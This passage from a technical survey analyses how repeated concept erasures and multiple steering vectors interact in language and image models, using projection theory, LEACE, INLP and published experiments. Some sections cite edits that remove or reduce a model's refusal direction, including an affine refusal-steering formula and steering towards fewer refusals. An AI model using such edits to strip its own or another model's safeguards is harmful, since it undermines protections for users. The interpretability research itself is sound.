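Averaging can still converge faster than alternation for particular activations. In the plane of the two concepts, it multiplies the component along u₁ − u₂ by (1 + c)/2 and the component along u₁ + u₂ by (1 − c)/2. An activation in this plane with equal read-outs on both concepts lies entirely along u₁ + u₂, so at c = 0.95 one averaging step leaves 2.5 percent of it. Alternation multiplies what remains by c² per cycle, or 0.90. The averaging factor (1 − c)/2 is smaller than c² exactly when c is above 0.5. This agrees with the threshold that Reich and Zalas prove, where starting points from which averaging is faster exist only at angles below 60 degrees. If two nearly parallel directions mostly measure one shared concept, many activations will have similar read-outs on both, and a single averaging step may work better than its worst case suggests.

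### Three or more edits

With three or more concepts, the angles between pairs no longer determine the speed. Badea and colleagues credit this observation to Deutsch and Hundal, and introduce the Friedrichs number to describe all the subspaces together. They take one vector mⱼ from each of the N kept subspaces, perpendicular to the intersection of them all, and define

c(K₁, …, K_N) = the largest value of [2/(N − 1)] × (sum of mⱼ·mₖ over all pairs)/(sum of ‖mⱼ‖²)

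The number lies between 0 and 1. It is zero if the parts of the subspaces outside their common intersection are all at right angles, and for two subspaces it is the cosine of the Friedrichs angle. Badea and colleagues also express it through the average of the N projections, which leads to a simple formula for concept directions. Erasing N independent directions and averaging the results gives I − UUᵀ/N. The nonzero eigenvalues of UUᵀ are the eigenvalues of the Gram matrix G = UᵀU, the table of inner products between the directions. If λ is the smallest of them, then

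c(K₁, …, K_N) = 1 − λ/(N − 1)

If three directions have pairwise cosines of −0.49, any two of them, treated as lines, are about 61 degrees apart, and erasing just those two takes four cycles to bring the error below 0.01. But the Gram matrix of all three has eigenvalues 1.49, 1.49 and 0.02, so the Friedrichs number is 0.99 and erasing all three takes 115 cycles. If the pairwise cosines were all +0.49, the lines would meet at the same angles, but the smallest eigenvalue would be 0.51, the Friedrichs number would be 0.745, and erasing all three would take five cycles. With only two directions, reversing one makes a negative cosine positive, but no choice of reversals makes three negative cosines all positive.

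The slow case arises because the three directions nearly cancel, with a sum of length only 0.24. An activation of length 1 along this sum has a read-out of just 0.08 on each concept, so each erasure removes very little of it, although the joint erasure removes it entirely. The third direction lies only 14 degrees outside the plane of the other two, so the joint erasure magnifies an error in estimating that direction about fourfold. The near-cancellation is not obvious from a table of pairwise cosines.

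Ordinary estimates can produce such an arrangement. Suppose a researcher compares three groups of texts, A, B and C, whose average activations are equally far apart. The differences A − B, B − C and C − A add up to zero, so they lie in one plane and their pairwise cosines are −0.5. If the researcher estimates each difference from separate texts, with independent errors about 14 percent as long as the differences, the cosines would typically change to about −0.49. The three directions then span a third dimension that is entirely noise, and the joint erasure removes it as thoroughly as the other two. If the cosines were exactly −0.5, the pseudoinverse would leave out the redundant dimension and the Friedrichs number would be 0.25. The researcher can detect the problem from the eigenvalues of the Gram matrix, since one of them is far smaller than the rest.

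*Ritt Operators and Convergence in the Method of Alternating Projections* (Badea and Seifert, 2015) reports that no exact error formula in terms of the Friedrichs number is known for alternation among more than two subspaces. The available bounds are conservative but have improved. For the three directions at −0.49, the 2010 bound of Badea and colleagues guarantees an error below 0.01 only after about 13 million cycles. Badea and Seifert's bound reduces this to 4,141, and Feshchenko's sharp one-cycle result for three subspaces reduces it to 459. Multiplying out the erasures themselves, which takes little work for three directions, gives the true figure of 115.

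Averaging projections is easier to analyse than alternating them. *Error Bounds for the Method of Simultaneous Projections with Infinitely Many Subspaces* (2020) contrasts the estimates for alternation with an exact error bound for averaged projections. For N independent directions, each averaging step multiplies the error by at most 1 − λ/N. This factor is 0.993 in the slow example, so averaging would take 689 steps.

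### What the theorems assume

All of these results require orthogonal projections. Applying an oblique projection twice also has the same effect as applying it once, but it removes a component along a slanted direction and can lengthen an activation. Reich and Zalas caution that principal angles may not be enough to describe such cases. Alternating between two oblique projections can make an activation grow without limit, although repeating either one alone would change it only once. Adding a steering vector is not a projection, and each repetition pushes the activation further.

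The theory also covers edits that set a read-out to a chosen value instead of zero. The activations with that value form an affine subspace (a subspace shifted from the origin). Thao shows that if two affine subspaces intersect, alternating projections onto them converge to a point in the intersection. Two edits can always reach both target values if their directions are independent, but not if they set different values along the same direction. In that case the process settles on an activation that meets one target and is as close as possible to the other.

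The directions must also stay fixed, and nothing else may change the activation between erasures. Repeated weight edits satisfy these conditions if each pass uses the original directions, because n passes turn every matrix W that writes to the stream into (E₂E₁)ⁿW. Erasing two concepts at each of 40 layers is different from running 40 cycles, because attention and MLP blocks add new vectors between erasures. Directions can also rotate from layer to layer, which is why *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* computes a separate basis for each layer.

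## Do fitted erasure methods avoid the order problem?

The theory so far assumes that both concept directions are fixed in advance. In practice, researchers estimate them from activations, and they can estimate the second direction before or after applying the first edit. Estimating it afterwards, known as refitting, removes most of the order problem, but fitting both erasers on the unedited model does not.

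### Iterative nullspace projection

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), from *Null It Out* (2020), trains a linear classifier to predict a concept and projects the classifier's weight vector w out of the activations. It then trains a new classifier on the edited activations and repeats until the classifiers can no longer predict the concept. The final edit is the product of these projections.

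These projections commute, although products of projections usually depend on their order. After the first round, every activation is perpendicular to w₁, so a component of the next weight vector along w₁ has no effect on the classifier's scores. Training with a penalty on large weights drives that component to zero. Each new direction is therefore perpendicular to all the earlier ones, and the product of the projections equals the joint erasure of all the directions. Without the penalty, part of the random starting weights can remain along w₁, and the researcher has to subtract it.

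Refitting works the same way across two concepts. In the example with gender and age directions 60 degrees apart, erasing gender changes the age direction from (0.5, 0.866) to (0, 0.866). A difference in means computed on the edited activations therefore gives the unit direction (0, 1), which is perpendicular to the gender direction. Erasing gender takes the activation (1, 0.577) to (0, 0.577), and erasing the refitted age direction takes it to zero, so neither concept has a read-out or a signal left. Erasing age first and then refitting gender removes the same plane. With INLP's classifiers, the two orders can remove different subspaces because the second classifier also depends on how much noise the first edit left in each direction.

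INLP needs many rounds because a classifier's direction is usually not the difference in means δ. When both groups of activations are Gaussian with the same covariance matrix Σ, the best classifier's weight vector w is proportional to Σ⁻¹δ, which gives less weight to noisy directions. Suppose δ is (1, 1) and the noise has variance 4 in the first coordinate and 1 in the second. Then w is proportional to (1, 4), and erasing it leaves 51 percent of the gap between the means. A second round removes the rest of the gap, but because this example has only two dimensions, it also removes all other information in the activations.

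*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) proposes erasing δ itself. In its experiments on gender in word embeddings, this single projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and changed fewer of the words' nearest neighbours. INLP did better, however, on WEAT, a test of stereotyped word associations.

### LEACE and whitening

LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) also removes the whole difference in means, but changes the activations as little as possible on average. Let μ be the mean activation and z the concept label. The whitening matrix T = Σ^(−1/2) rescales the activations so that they have equal variance in every direction, and Q is the orthogonal projection onto the span of T·Cov(x, z). The formula in *LEACE* is then

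x becomes x − T⁻¹QT(x − μ)

A pseudoinverse replaces T⁻¹ when the activations do not vary in every direction. The formula whitens the activation, finds the part that is correlated with the concept, undoes the whitening and subtracts the result. For a concept with two values, it reduces to

x becomes x − δ · (w·(x − μ))/(w·δ), with w = Σ⁻¹δ

LEACE therefore measures the concept along the classifier's direction and subtracts along the difference in means. The projection is oblique when these directions differ, as they usually do. The table compares the three methods in the example above, assuming equal-sized groups.

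| Edit | Measures along | Subtracts along | Gap left | Mean squared change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, first round | w | w | 51% | 1.54 |
| Difference in means | δ | δ | 0 | 3.0 |
| LEACE | w | δ | 0 | 2.1 |

The smaller change can do much less damage to a language model's predictions. *LEACE* removed part-of-speech information from the input to every layer of LLaMA 7B, which raised the model's prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. Spectral attribute removal (SAL), which uses an orthogonal projection and doesn't correct for the mean, raised it to 3.24, which is worse than the 2.90 from predicting each token by its overall frequency alone. Erasing random subspaces of the same size left the loss at 0.69.

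*LEACE* also compared its method with INLP on BERT, an older language model, using 18 part-of-speech tags. LEACE removed 17 dimensions. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360, and a classifier could still predict the tags better than by always guessing the most common one.

The alternating-projection error c²ⁿ⁻¹ requires orthogonal projections, so it does not apply directly to LEACE. It does apply after whitening if both erasers come from the same unedited activations. They then share T, and their product is

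T⁻¹(I − Q₂)(I − Q₁)T

The two middle factors are ordinary orthogonal erasures. Here c is the cosine between Tδ₁ and Tδ₂, and the formula gives the error in whitened length. Undoing the whitening can magnify this error by up to the ratio of the activations' largest standard deviation to their smallest.

The angle between the original directions therefore may not show whether two LEACE erasers will interfere. The directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, but if the total variances along the two axes are 4 and 1, their cosine after whitening is −0.6. LEACE erasers for these concepts would interfere, although orthogonal erasures would not. If the erasers are fitted on different datasets, such as biographies for gender and quiz questions for truthfulness, their whitenings generally differ, so no single angle describes the pair.

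Refitting avoids this calculation. If a researcher fits LEACE for concept 1, applies it, and then fits it again for concept 2 on the same edited texts, the result equals a single LEACE eraser for both labels. The order makes no difference because, in whitened coordinates, the second step removes only the part of Tδ₂ that the first step left.

### Fitting before or after the first edit

According to *LEACE*, a linear predictor can do no better than a constant guess exactly when the activations have zero covariance with the concept's label. Let x′ be the activations after an eraser for concept 1. For any later linear edit with matrix A and constant b,

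Cov(x′, z₁) = 0

Cov(Ax′ + b, z₁) = A·Cov(x′, z₁) = 0

No later linear edit can therefore restore linear information about the first concept, whether it is another erasure or a constant steering vector. The second concept has no such protection. An eraser P₂ fitted on unedited activations satisfies P₂Cov(x, z₂) = 0, but after an earlier eraser P₁ the covariance is

Cov(P₂P₁x, z₂) = P₂P₁Cov(x, z₂)

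P₁ usually turns Cov(x, z₂) to a direction that a fixed P₂ does not remove. This is why the second concept's signal survived a pair of fixed erasures even though its old read-out was zero. Refitting P₂ to remove P₁Cov(x, z₂) brings both covariances to zero. When the two directions are nearly parallel, however, the refitted direction may be mostly sampling error, as with any joint erasure.

The same problem arises between layers. *LEACE* warns that fitting an eraser for each layer of the clean model and then applying them all together may not erase the concept, because each edit changes the activations that later layers receive. Its procedure, concept scrubbing, fits and applies an eraser at the first layer, runs the edited activations through that layer, and fits the next eraser on the output.

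### Correlated labels

A researcher can erase several concepts jointly by concatenating their labels into one vector z and running LEACE once. This removes every direction that covaries with any of the labels, so there is no order to choose. But because LEACE relies on covariance, it can also remove other features that occur alongside a concept in the data.

Suppose a model represents profession and gender on separate, perpendicular coordinates. The first is 1 for nurses and 0 for surgeons, and the second is 1 for women and 0 for men. The dataset has equal numbers of men and women, but 80 percent of the women and 20 percent of the men are nurses. The average difference between women and men is (0.6, 1), and between nurses and surgeons it is (1, 0.6). These estimated directions are only 28 degrees apart, although the model's coordinates for the two concepts are perpendicular. After whitening,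 their cosine is 0.6, the same as the correlation between the labels.

LEACE for gender then changes the profession coordinate too. It moves female nurses from 1 to 0.7 and male nurses from 1 to 1.3, while female surgeons move from 0 to −0.3 and male surgeons from 0 to 0.3. Women and men now both average 0.5 across the two professions, as the guarantee requires, but men and women in the same profession differ by 0.6, up from 0. The average gap between nurses and surgeons shrinks from 1 to 0.64. Fitting on texts with equal numbers of men and women in each profession would avoid this, but the guarantee would then hold only for data with that balance.

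A related effect occurs with real biographies. *LEACE* removed gender from BERT's representations of them and measured how often a classifier correctly identified the profession of women and men who had the same job. The typical difference between the two rates fell from 0.198 to 0.084, and accuracy fell from 79.3 to 77.3 percent. Retraining the classifier on the edited representations raised accuracy to 78.1 percent but also raised the difference to 0.158. LEACE makes the average representation of all men equal to that of all women, but differences can remain within a profession.

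*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) proposes SPLICE, which erases the covariance with an unwanted concept (P·Cov(x, z) = 0) and exactly preserves the covariance with a wanted one (P·Cov(x, y) = Cov(x, y)). This is possible only if the two covariance subspaces share no direction after whitening, and the result matches LEACE only if the subspaces are perpendicular after whitening. In the nurse example, SPLICE restores the gap between professions to 1 but widens the difference between male and female nurses from 0.6 to 0.94, so preserving what correlates with profession does not ensure that men and women in that profession are treated alike.

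Holstege and colleagues also prove that choosing SPLICE over LEACE makes no difference to a linear classifier retrained on the edited activations without a penalty on its weights. Both methods remove the same subspace, and retraining compensates for any other differences between the edits. The choice does matter for a language model, because its later layers are not retrained.

When two concepts are perfectly correlated, no method can erase one and keep the other. Guerner and colleagues imagine a language in which "walk" appears only in the plural and "go" only in the singular. The verb then reveals the grammatical number, so erasing all information about number also erases the verb. They propose measuring erasure under an artificial distribution in which the erased concept varies independently of everything else. *MANCE* (2026) builds correlation into its tests more directly, by pairing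 each concept it erases with a control concept that should survive. In one pair, the labels "male" and "wearing lipstick" for photographs of faces have a correlation with an absolute value of about 0.80.

### The multilingual erasure study

*Iterative Multilingual Spectral Attribute Erasure* is one of the few studies to compare two orders of erasure. Its method, IMSAE, removes a demographic attribute one group of languages at a time. For each group, it computes the covariance between activations and the attribute, applies all the earlier projections to that covariance, and removes the strongest remaining directions. The experiments cover eight languages and five attributes: gender, race, age, country and a user's reputation on a website.

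A simpler baseline pools all the languages and fits one eraser, but this can leave bias in each language. If the gender difference is (1, 0.5) in English and (1, −0.5) in German, pooling equal amounts of data from each gives an average difference of (1, 0). Erasing that direction leaves half a unit of difference in both languages, with opposite signs.

The table shows results for predicting professions from biographies. Each figure is the percentage-point gap between a classifier's accuracy for men and for women in the same profession, averaged over the study's English, German and French results.

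| Model | No edit | Pooled eraser | IMSAE, all three languages | Eraser from the same language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual BERT | 21.9 | 19.5 | 19.5 | 20.1 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 21.8 | 21.4 | 18.9 | 18.0 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 20.1 | 19.6 | 18.1 | 18.1 |

IMSAE clearly beat pooling on the two larger models, but it did no better there than an eraser fitted on the target language alone. It reduced task accuracy much more when the attribute and task labels were strongly correlated. One test used posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. The task was to predict whether a post was helpful, and the attribute was the author's reputation. Upvotes determine both. For Portuguese posts in LLaMA 3.1 8B, IMSAE cut the gap between high- and low-reputation authors from 22.4 to 8.8 points, but accuracy fell from 82.6 to 64.3 percent.

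The IMSAE algorithm helps explain why removing the shared directions before or after the language-specific ones made little practical difference. IMSAE projects each new covariance before using it, so every new direction is perpendicular to those already removed. The covariance for all languages together is the sum of the separate covariances, so it adds no directions outside their span. If each step removes exactly the directions in which the covariance is nonzero, both orders erase the same subspace. Order can matter only if a step misses some of those directions or removes others.

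Any method that refits in this way should therefore show a small order effect, even for unrelated concepts. We can infer little from this result about erasers that different people fit separately on the original model and then combine.

### Joint erasure in image models

Developers of image generators often want to remove many concepts at once, such as copyrighted characters. *Precise, Fast, and Low-cost Concept Erasure in Value Space* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents AdaVD, a method that uses the joint span of the unwanted concepts to edit the vectors that carry a prompt's content into the image. AdaVD makes the concepts' vectors perpendicular with the Gram–Schmidt procedure, then subtracts the prompt's component along each.

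AdaVD erased Snoopy, then Snoopy and Mickey Mouse, then both together with SpongeBob. The score for how well images matched Snoopy prompts fell from 28.5 to 20.3 with only Snoopy erased, and was 19.4 with all three erased. Pictures of Pikachu, which the method should leave alone, changed by 5.8, 5.8 and 6.9 on a standard measure of distance between sets of images. For SPM, a competing method that fine-tunes the model, the distances were 23.9, 31.8 and 39.8. AdaVD also weakens the erasure for words that have little to do with the unwanted concepts, so its results are not due to the projection alone.

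Canizales and colleagues use an edit for image classifiers that sets the read-outs of erased concepts to zero and keeps the other read-outs unchanged. Two such edits compose exactly, so erasing gender while preserving age and then erasing age while preserving gender gives the joint erasure, as does the reverse order. However, for two concepts, the smallest edit of this kind is 1/√(1 − c²) times as long as an ordinary erasure.

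*Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) similarly requires that a change to a model's weights have no effect on a chosen set of concept vectors. The method can solve for several unwanted concepts together, but in a test on ten kinds of object in Stable Diffusion 1.4, the researchers erased one at a time. On average, a classifier recognised the erased object in 0.8 percent of images, down from 85.9 percent, and recognition of the other nine fell by 2.4 points. With an earlier method that balances erasure against preservation by least squares, the classifier still recognised the erased object in 7.8 percent of images, and recognition of the others fell by 6.7 points.

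In theory, the constraint should have preserved the other objects perfectly, but its guarantee covers only the vectors used in the calculation. Zhang and colleagues attribute the remaining damage to the model adding information about each word's position to the concept vectors, and to attention mixing information between words.

### What a nonlinear reader can recover

Linear erasure makes the groups' averages equal, but their distributions can still differ. For example, if half of one group's activations are −1 and half are 1, while the other group's are all 0, both averages are 0. No linear predictor can use the difference, but a nonlinear one can square the activation, which gives 1 for the first group and 0 for the second.

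*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) points out that nonlinear predictors can still recover a concept after linear erasure. On a dataset of tweets labelled as African-American or Standard American English, a small neural network identified the label from the original representations with 88.0 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

Saillenfest and Lemberger's own method, LEOPARD, searches for an orthogonal projection that makes the groups' whole distributions alike. It works best after an orthogonal version of LEACE. The second projection acts only inside the subspace that the first one keeps, so the two combine into a single orthogonal projection. On the tweets, keeping 15 dimensions lowered the network's accuracy to 57.2 percent, but accuracy at telling happy tweets from sad ones also fell, from 75.8 to 70.2 percent. To erase several concepts,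 they suggest adding the concepts' objectives together and fitting one projection, which would again avoid choosing an order.

In a language model, the next nonlinear component to read the edited activations is usually the MLP in the same or the following layer. It could compute something like the square in the example above and write the result to the residual stream, where the two groups' averages would differ again. The proof that later edits cannot restore an erased concept covers only linear edits, so a stack of erasers that passes every linear test at one layer has to be tested again at the next.

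## Do steering vectors add up?

Steering vectors can be added at the same layer in any order, whereas the order of erasures can matter. But each vector also changes the read-out of every concept whose direction overlaps with its own, so vectors can weaken or strengthen one another's effects. Results differ on how much this matters. Some researchers have steered two or three behaviours at once, while others lost much of each effect when they added a second vector.

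### How overlap changes the read-outs

Let u₁ and u₂ be unit directions with cosine c, and let an edit add them at strengths a₁ and a₂. The activation x becomes x + a₁u₁ + a₂u₂, so the read-outs change by

a₁ + ca₂ on u₁

ca₁ + a₂ on u₂

When two steering vectors are added, each read-out changes by its own vector's strength plus c times the other's, where c is the inner product of the two directions. For any number of directions, the list of changes is Ga, where a is the list of strengths and G is the Gram matrix, the table of inner products that also appears in the formula for joint erasure. The interference is therefore the same for every text, whereas the residue of two erasures depends on the text.

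The sign of c matters when vectors are added, although it made no difference to a pair of erasures. *ORBIT* (Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues, 2026) measured the cosines between vectors for five conversational tones at layer 14 of Llama-3.2-3B. The vectors for "concise" and "expert" had a cosine of −0.45, so adding one unit of each raises each read-out by only 0.55. The vectors for "casual" and "empathetic" had a cosine of 0.46, so the same strengths raise each read-out by 1.46. A pair could also be nearly perpendicular at one layer and strongly opposed at another.

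Differences in length can make cancellation worse. Among vectors for personality traits in the same model, the longest was 2.8 times as long as the shortest at layer 7 and 1.4 times as long at layer 14. If two vectors differed in length by a factor of 2.8 and had a cosine of −0.45, adding both would change the shorter one's read-out by 1 − 0.45 × 2.8 = −0.26, pushing its concept the wrong way. Scaling every vector to unit length prevents this, but the researcher then has to choose all the strengths.

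In principle, the right strengths follow from G. To change the read-outs by chosen amounts w, solve Ga = w. With two directions, raising the first read-out by 1 and leaving the second alone takes

a₁ = 1/(1 − c²) and a₂ = −c/(1 − c²)

At c = 0.87, an angle of about 30 degrees, the strengths are 4.1 and −3.6. The two additions largely cancel, but the vector that remains, which is perpendicular to u₂ and isolates the first concept, has length 2.0, twice that of a plain unit addition. The strength of 4.1 also multiplies any error in the estimate of u₁, so an error of length 0.1 becomes 0.41 in the added vector.

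How strongly we must steer depends on the changes we want as well as the angle between the vectors. At the same cosine, raising both read-outs by 1 takes strengths of only 0.53 each, and the total vector has a length of 1.03. Raising one by 1 and lowering the other by 1 takes strengths of 7.7 and −7.7, and the total vector has a length of 3.9.

### Adding and erasing in the same stack

An addition and an erasure do not commute unless their directions are perpendicular. If E₁ erases u₁ and the other edit adds a vector v at strength a, the two orders give

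E₁x + av (erase, then add)

E₁x + aE₁v (add, then erase)

The results of the two orders differ by a(u₁·v)u₁. In the earlier example, the gender and age directions are 60 degrees apart and both read-outs start at 1. Erasing gender and then adding one unit of age gives (0.5, 1.443). The addition brings back a gender read-out of 0.5, and the age read-out is 1.5. Adding age first and then erasing gender gives (0, 1.443), with a gender read-out of 0. The age read-out is then 1.25, which is 0.25 lower than in the first order because the erasure removes a quarter of the addition's effect on age.

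The gender read-out is 0.5 for every text, so it carries no information about gender, but it could still activate a component that responds above some threshold. If we erase gender at every layer, as Arditi and colleagues did with refusal, the next erasure removes this read-out, and the second result applies from there on.

Order matters most when both edits use the same direction. An erasure wipes out an earlier addition completely, but an addition after an erasure sets the read-out to a fixed value, whatever it was before. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* builds its method on the second order. If m is the average activation for texts without the behaviour and δ is the difference in means, the edit is

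x becomes x − u(u·x) + u(u·m) + sδ

Setting s to 0 gives every text the average read-out of texts without the behaviour, and 1 gives the average of texts with it. Plain addition keeps each text's starting value, so the same strength can affect prompts differently. In tests on Llama 3 8B, the combined edit made refusal depend less on the prompt than addition alone did.

### Do the read-outs predict the text?

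The Gram matrix G describes activations exactly, but users see only the text. In *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026) tested whether using G to correct the steering strengths also separates the effects on answers about climate policy. They steered towards four values: accuracy, technology and economics, social justice, and duties to future generations. When they estimated the directions from contrasting prompts, the cosines between directions in Llama-3.1-8B ranged from 0.70 to 0.85. If every cosine were 0.78, adding one direction at strength 1 would raise each of the other three read-outs by 0.78. Raising one read-out by 1 without changing the others would take a strength of 3.5 on its own direction and −1.1 on each of the other three.

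The main test used Llama-3.2-3B and 200 questions. Judges compared each steered answer with an unsteered one and chose the one that emphasized a given value more, so steering had no effect if they chose the steered answer 50 percent of the time.

| Directions and strengths | Target value | Other values | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average differences, plain addition | 55.2% | 49.4% | 5.9 points |
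| Average differences, corrected with G | 56.8% | 42.9% | 14.0 points |
| Classifier weights, plain addition | 55.5% | 49.7% | 5.8 points |
| Separate layers | 50.6% | 49.1% | 1.5 points |

The first two rows use the same directions, so the improvement is good evidence that overlap causes some of the interference. Pan and colleagues point out that raising the strength multiplies the intended and unintended changes by the same factor, so that alone could not have produced the improvement.

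However, the read-outs do not predict the percentages well. Under plain addition, the overlap should have raised emphasis on the other three values, but their emphasis stayed near 50 percent. The correction should have left those values unchanged, but their emphasis fell to 42.9 percent. This may be because an answer that says more about one value has less room for the others. The overlap could have offset this loss until the correction removed the overlap.

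Small cosines did not guarantee separate effects either. The classifier directions were nearly perpendicular to each other, with cosines below 0.20, yet they separated the values no better than the uncorrected average differences. They were also nearly perpendicular to the average differences. Pan and colleagues conclude that the directions that detect a value are not the ones that steer it, and describe the classifier directions as causally inert. The table only partly supports that description, since adding the classifier directions raised the target value about as often as adding the average differences did.

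*Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) reports a more extreme mismatch. In the outputs of some attention heads, texts that express a concept score higher along a direction, but adding that direction makes the model express the concept less. The Gram matrix would give the correct read-out for such a vector, but using that read-out to predict behaviour would give the wrong sign.

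Side effects can also run in only one direction. The Gram matrix is symmetric, so two unit vectors added at equal strengths should affect each other's read-outs equally. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) steered summaries written by 13 models. In the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, a toxicity vector made summaries more negative, but a sentiment vector barely changed their toxicity. Unequal vector lengths could contribute, but safety training probably matters more. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, even the toxicity vector had no visible effect on toxicity below a strength of 2, so a smaller change in the toxicity read-out, such as one from a sentiment vector, could easily go unnoticed in the text.

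### One merged vector or several layers

Van der Weij, Poesio and Schoots (2024) ran an early test of steering several behaviours at once in *Extending Activation Steering to Broad Skills and Multiple Behaviours*, using Llama 2 7B Chat. The behaviours were myopia (preferring a smaller reward now to a larger one later), wealth-seeking, agreeableness, anti-immigration views and political sycophancy. The researchers estimated each vector from about 500 multiple-choice questions, then counted how often the model's answers to other questions matched the behaviour.

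They first merged all five vectors into one at layer 15, trying eight versions with sums or means, equal or tuned weights, and addition or subtraction. Only myopia kept a substantial effect in the intended direction, and its results were erratic. Wealth-seeking lost most of its effect in every version, and anti-immigration views generally moved in the wrong direction. Some versions made the model give nearly the same answer to every question.

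The researchers then injected the five vectors at five consecutive layers, 11 to 15. Myopia and wealth-seeking now changed about as much as they did with their own vectors alone. The effects on agreeableness and anti-immigration views were weaker and less stable. Sycophancy hardly changed, but its vector had not worked alone either. At strengths of 1 and −1, the model's accuracy at predicting the next token fell by only a couple of percentage points.

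This comparison favoured separate layers in other ways too. Van der Weij and colleagues tried 81 overall strengths for the separate injections but only eight merged vectors. Half of those eight were means, which give each vector a fifth of the strength it would have in a sum. The vectors also still combine when they are injected at separate layers. By layer 15, all five are in the residual stream, and later layers receive their sum plus whatever the layers in between have added in response. The researchers had expected these responses to cause problems, but found them less harmful than merging.

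Pan and colleagues found no such advantage. In their test, steering at separate layers barely affected even the target value, and it separated the values less well than any single-layer method. Spreading vectors over several layers therefore does not reliably fix overlap.

Kang and colleagues had more success, using vectors that barely overlapped. They steered four Llama and Qwen models, with 8 to 70 billion parameters, towards another language, shorter answers and fewer refusals. They scaled each vector to unit length and added it at a layer where it worked well alone. The language vector worked best at an early layer, and they added the other two at the same later layer. For comparison, they gave the same models written instructions to make these changes.

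Language combined with reduced refusal beat the instructions on average in all four models. Language combined with conciseness generally did worse than the instructions and varied more between languages. All three together beat the instructions in every model, but their results varied the most between languages. Combining all three also tests merging on a small scale, because the conciseness and refusal vectors are added at the same layer. They are nearly perpendicular there, which may explain why they combined better than the five merged behaviours.

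Kang and colleagues suggest that vectors may need to be perpendicular to compose. In Qwen2.5-32B, adding the refusal vector to language steering lowered the score only for German and Russian, the two languages whose vectors had the highest late-layer cosines with the refusal vector. Kang and colleagues call this evidence preliminary. They also attribute the weaker results for language and conciseness to a slight positive cosine at late layers. The Gram matrix gives little support for that explanation, because a positive cosine strengthens both read-outs when an edit adds both vectors. A positive cosine could do harm if it made the combined push too strong, but a slight overlap would add little to the push.

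The comparison with instructions also favours combinations that include reduced refusal. The models often refused even when instructed not to, so the vectors were compared against a low score. A request for a short answer in German is much easier to follow. The difference between the two pairs may therefore partly reflect how well instructions work for each pair.

### Results with more vectors

*On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (Subbiah, Hall and McKeown, 2026) tests 36 vectors for writing preferences, such as a formal tone, rhetorical questions or rhyme. It compares several ways to combine vectors in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The separate-layers method applies each vector at its own layer and strength. The tuned mean scales two vectors to their own best strengths, then averages them. The unit mean scales each vector to length 1, averages them, and multiplies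 the result by one shared strength. The orthogonalised version removes the second vector's component along the first before combining them.

The table shows their results for applying two vectors at once. A judge model scored the outputs from 0 to 100 for coherence and for expression of the preferences. The brackets show the change in expression compared with using one vector alone.

| Method | Qwen expression | Qwen coherence | Llama expression | Llama coherence |
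|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonalised | 46.8 (−28.5) | 36.8 | 56.5 (−15.7) | 56.0 |
| Separate layers | 49.9 (−26.6) | 40.5 | 53.0 (−18.9) | 47.7 |
| Tuned mean | 45.4 (−29.9) | 47.9 | 52.3 (−19.9) | 65.0 |
| Unit mean, layer 16 | 36.5 (−40.1) | 97.0 | 46.2 (−25.7) | 94.5 |
| Unit mean, layer 20 | 56.4 (−20.1) | 75.9 | 49.2 (−22.7) | 87.6 |

Every method lost at least 15 points of expression, and only the unit mean kept coherence above the researchers' threshold of 75. The first three methods overlap, because the orthogonalised version and the tuned mean both revert to separate layers when two vectors have different best layers.

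Subbiah and colleagues then combined up to four vectors in emails and summaries. The requested styles became weaker with each added vector, and with four vectors most methods produced none of the requested style or moved the text away from it. Interference cannot explain all of this failure, because many vectors that worked on the short questions used to estimate them had weaker effects in emails and summaries even when used alone.

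Ghasemi and colleagues, who propose replacing plain addition with a rotation, also found that addition became less reliable with more vectors. They tested three models with five tones and five personality traits, and set the strengths separately for each combination, as high as they could while keeping the output coherent. With one vector, the target score improved in 93 to 100 percent of cases, depending on the model and the set of attributes. With two vectors, only 29 to 58 percent of the targeted attributes improved, and with three, 28 to 58 percent.

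Their judge's scoring may have exaggerated the decline. For tones in Llama-3.2-3B, the average unsteered score was 3.80 out of 10 when the judge rated one tone, 5.06 when it rated two and 5.22 when it rated three. These averages should have been about the same, because the tests cover every combination of the five tones and so count each tone equally. The judge seems to have given higher scores when it rated several tones together, which left less room for steering to raise them.

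Results also depend heavily on which behaviours a researcher combines. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, tested all 171 pairs of 19 traits in Qwen3-8B, adding both vectors at one layer and at the highest strength in their range. They called a pair constructive if both traits scored at least 50 out of 100 and neither lost more than 20 points compared with steering it alone. Sixty-four pairs met both conditions. In another 67, one trait dominated while the other lost more than 20 points, and in the remaining 40, both traits lost more than 20 points.

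Three of the 19 traits were defaults, which the model already expressed strongly without steering. None of the 40 pairs in which both traits suffered included a default. Of the 120 pairs without a default, 35 (29 percent) were constructive, compared with 29 of the 51 pairs with one (57 percent). The better results with defaults are weak evidence that the vectors add up, because a default trait can keep a high score even if its vector does nothing.

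### Why the experiments disagree

Some of the losses would occur even with perpendicular vectors. Braun and colleagues found that even a single vector led to invented facts and repetitive text at strengths above about 2. Suppose a model's text stays coherent only while the length of the total added vector is within some limit. A single vector can be as long as the limit, but two perpendicular vectors of equal length can each be only 71 percent as long, and four only 50 percent, because the length of the sum grows with the square root of the number of vectors.

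These figures change when the vectors overlap. If two equal additions have a cosine of c and their sum has length 1, each read-out rises by √((1 + c)/2). That is 0.85 for the casual and empathetic tones, whose cosine is 0.46, and 0.52 for the concise and expert tones, whose cosine is −0.45. Positive overlap therefore helps to raise both concepts together but makes it harder to raise only one. Pan and colleagues wanted to move one value at a time, so they had to correct for cosines that would have helped if they had wanted to promote all four.

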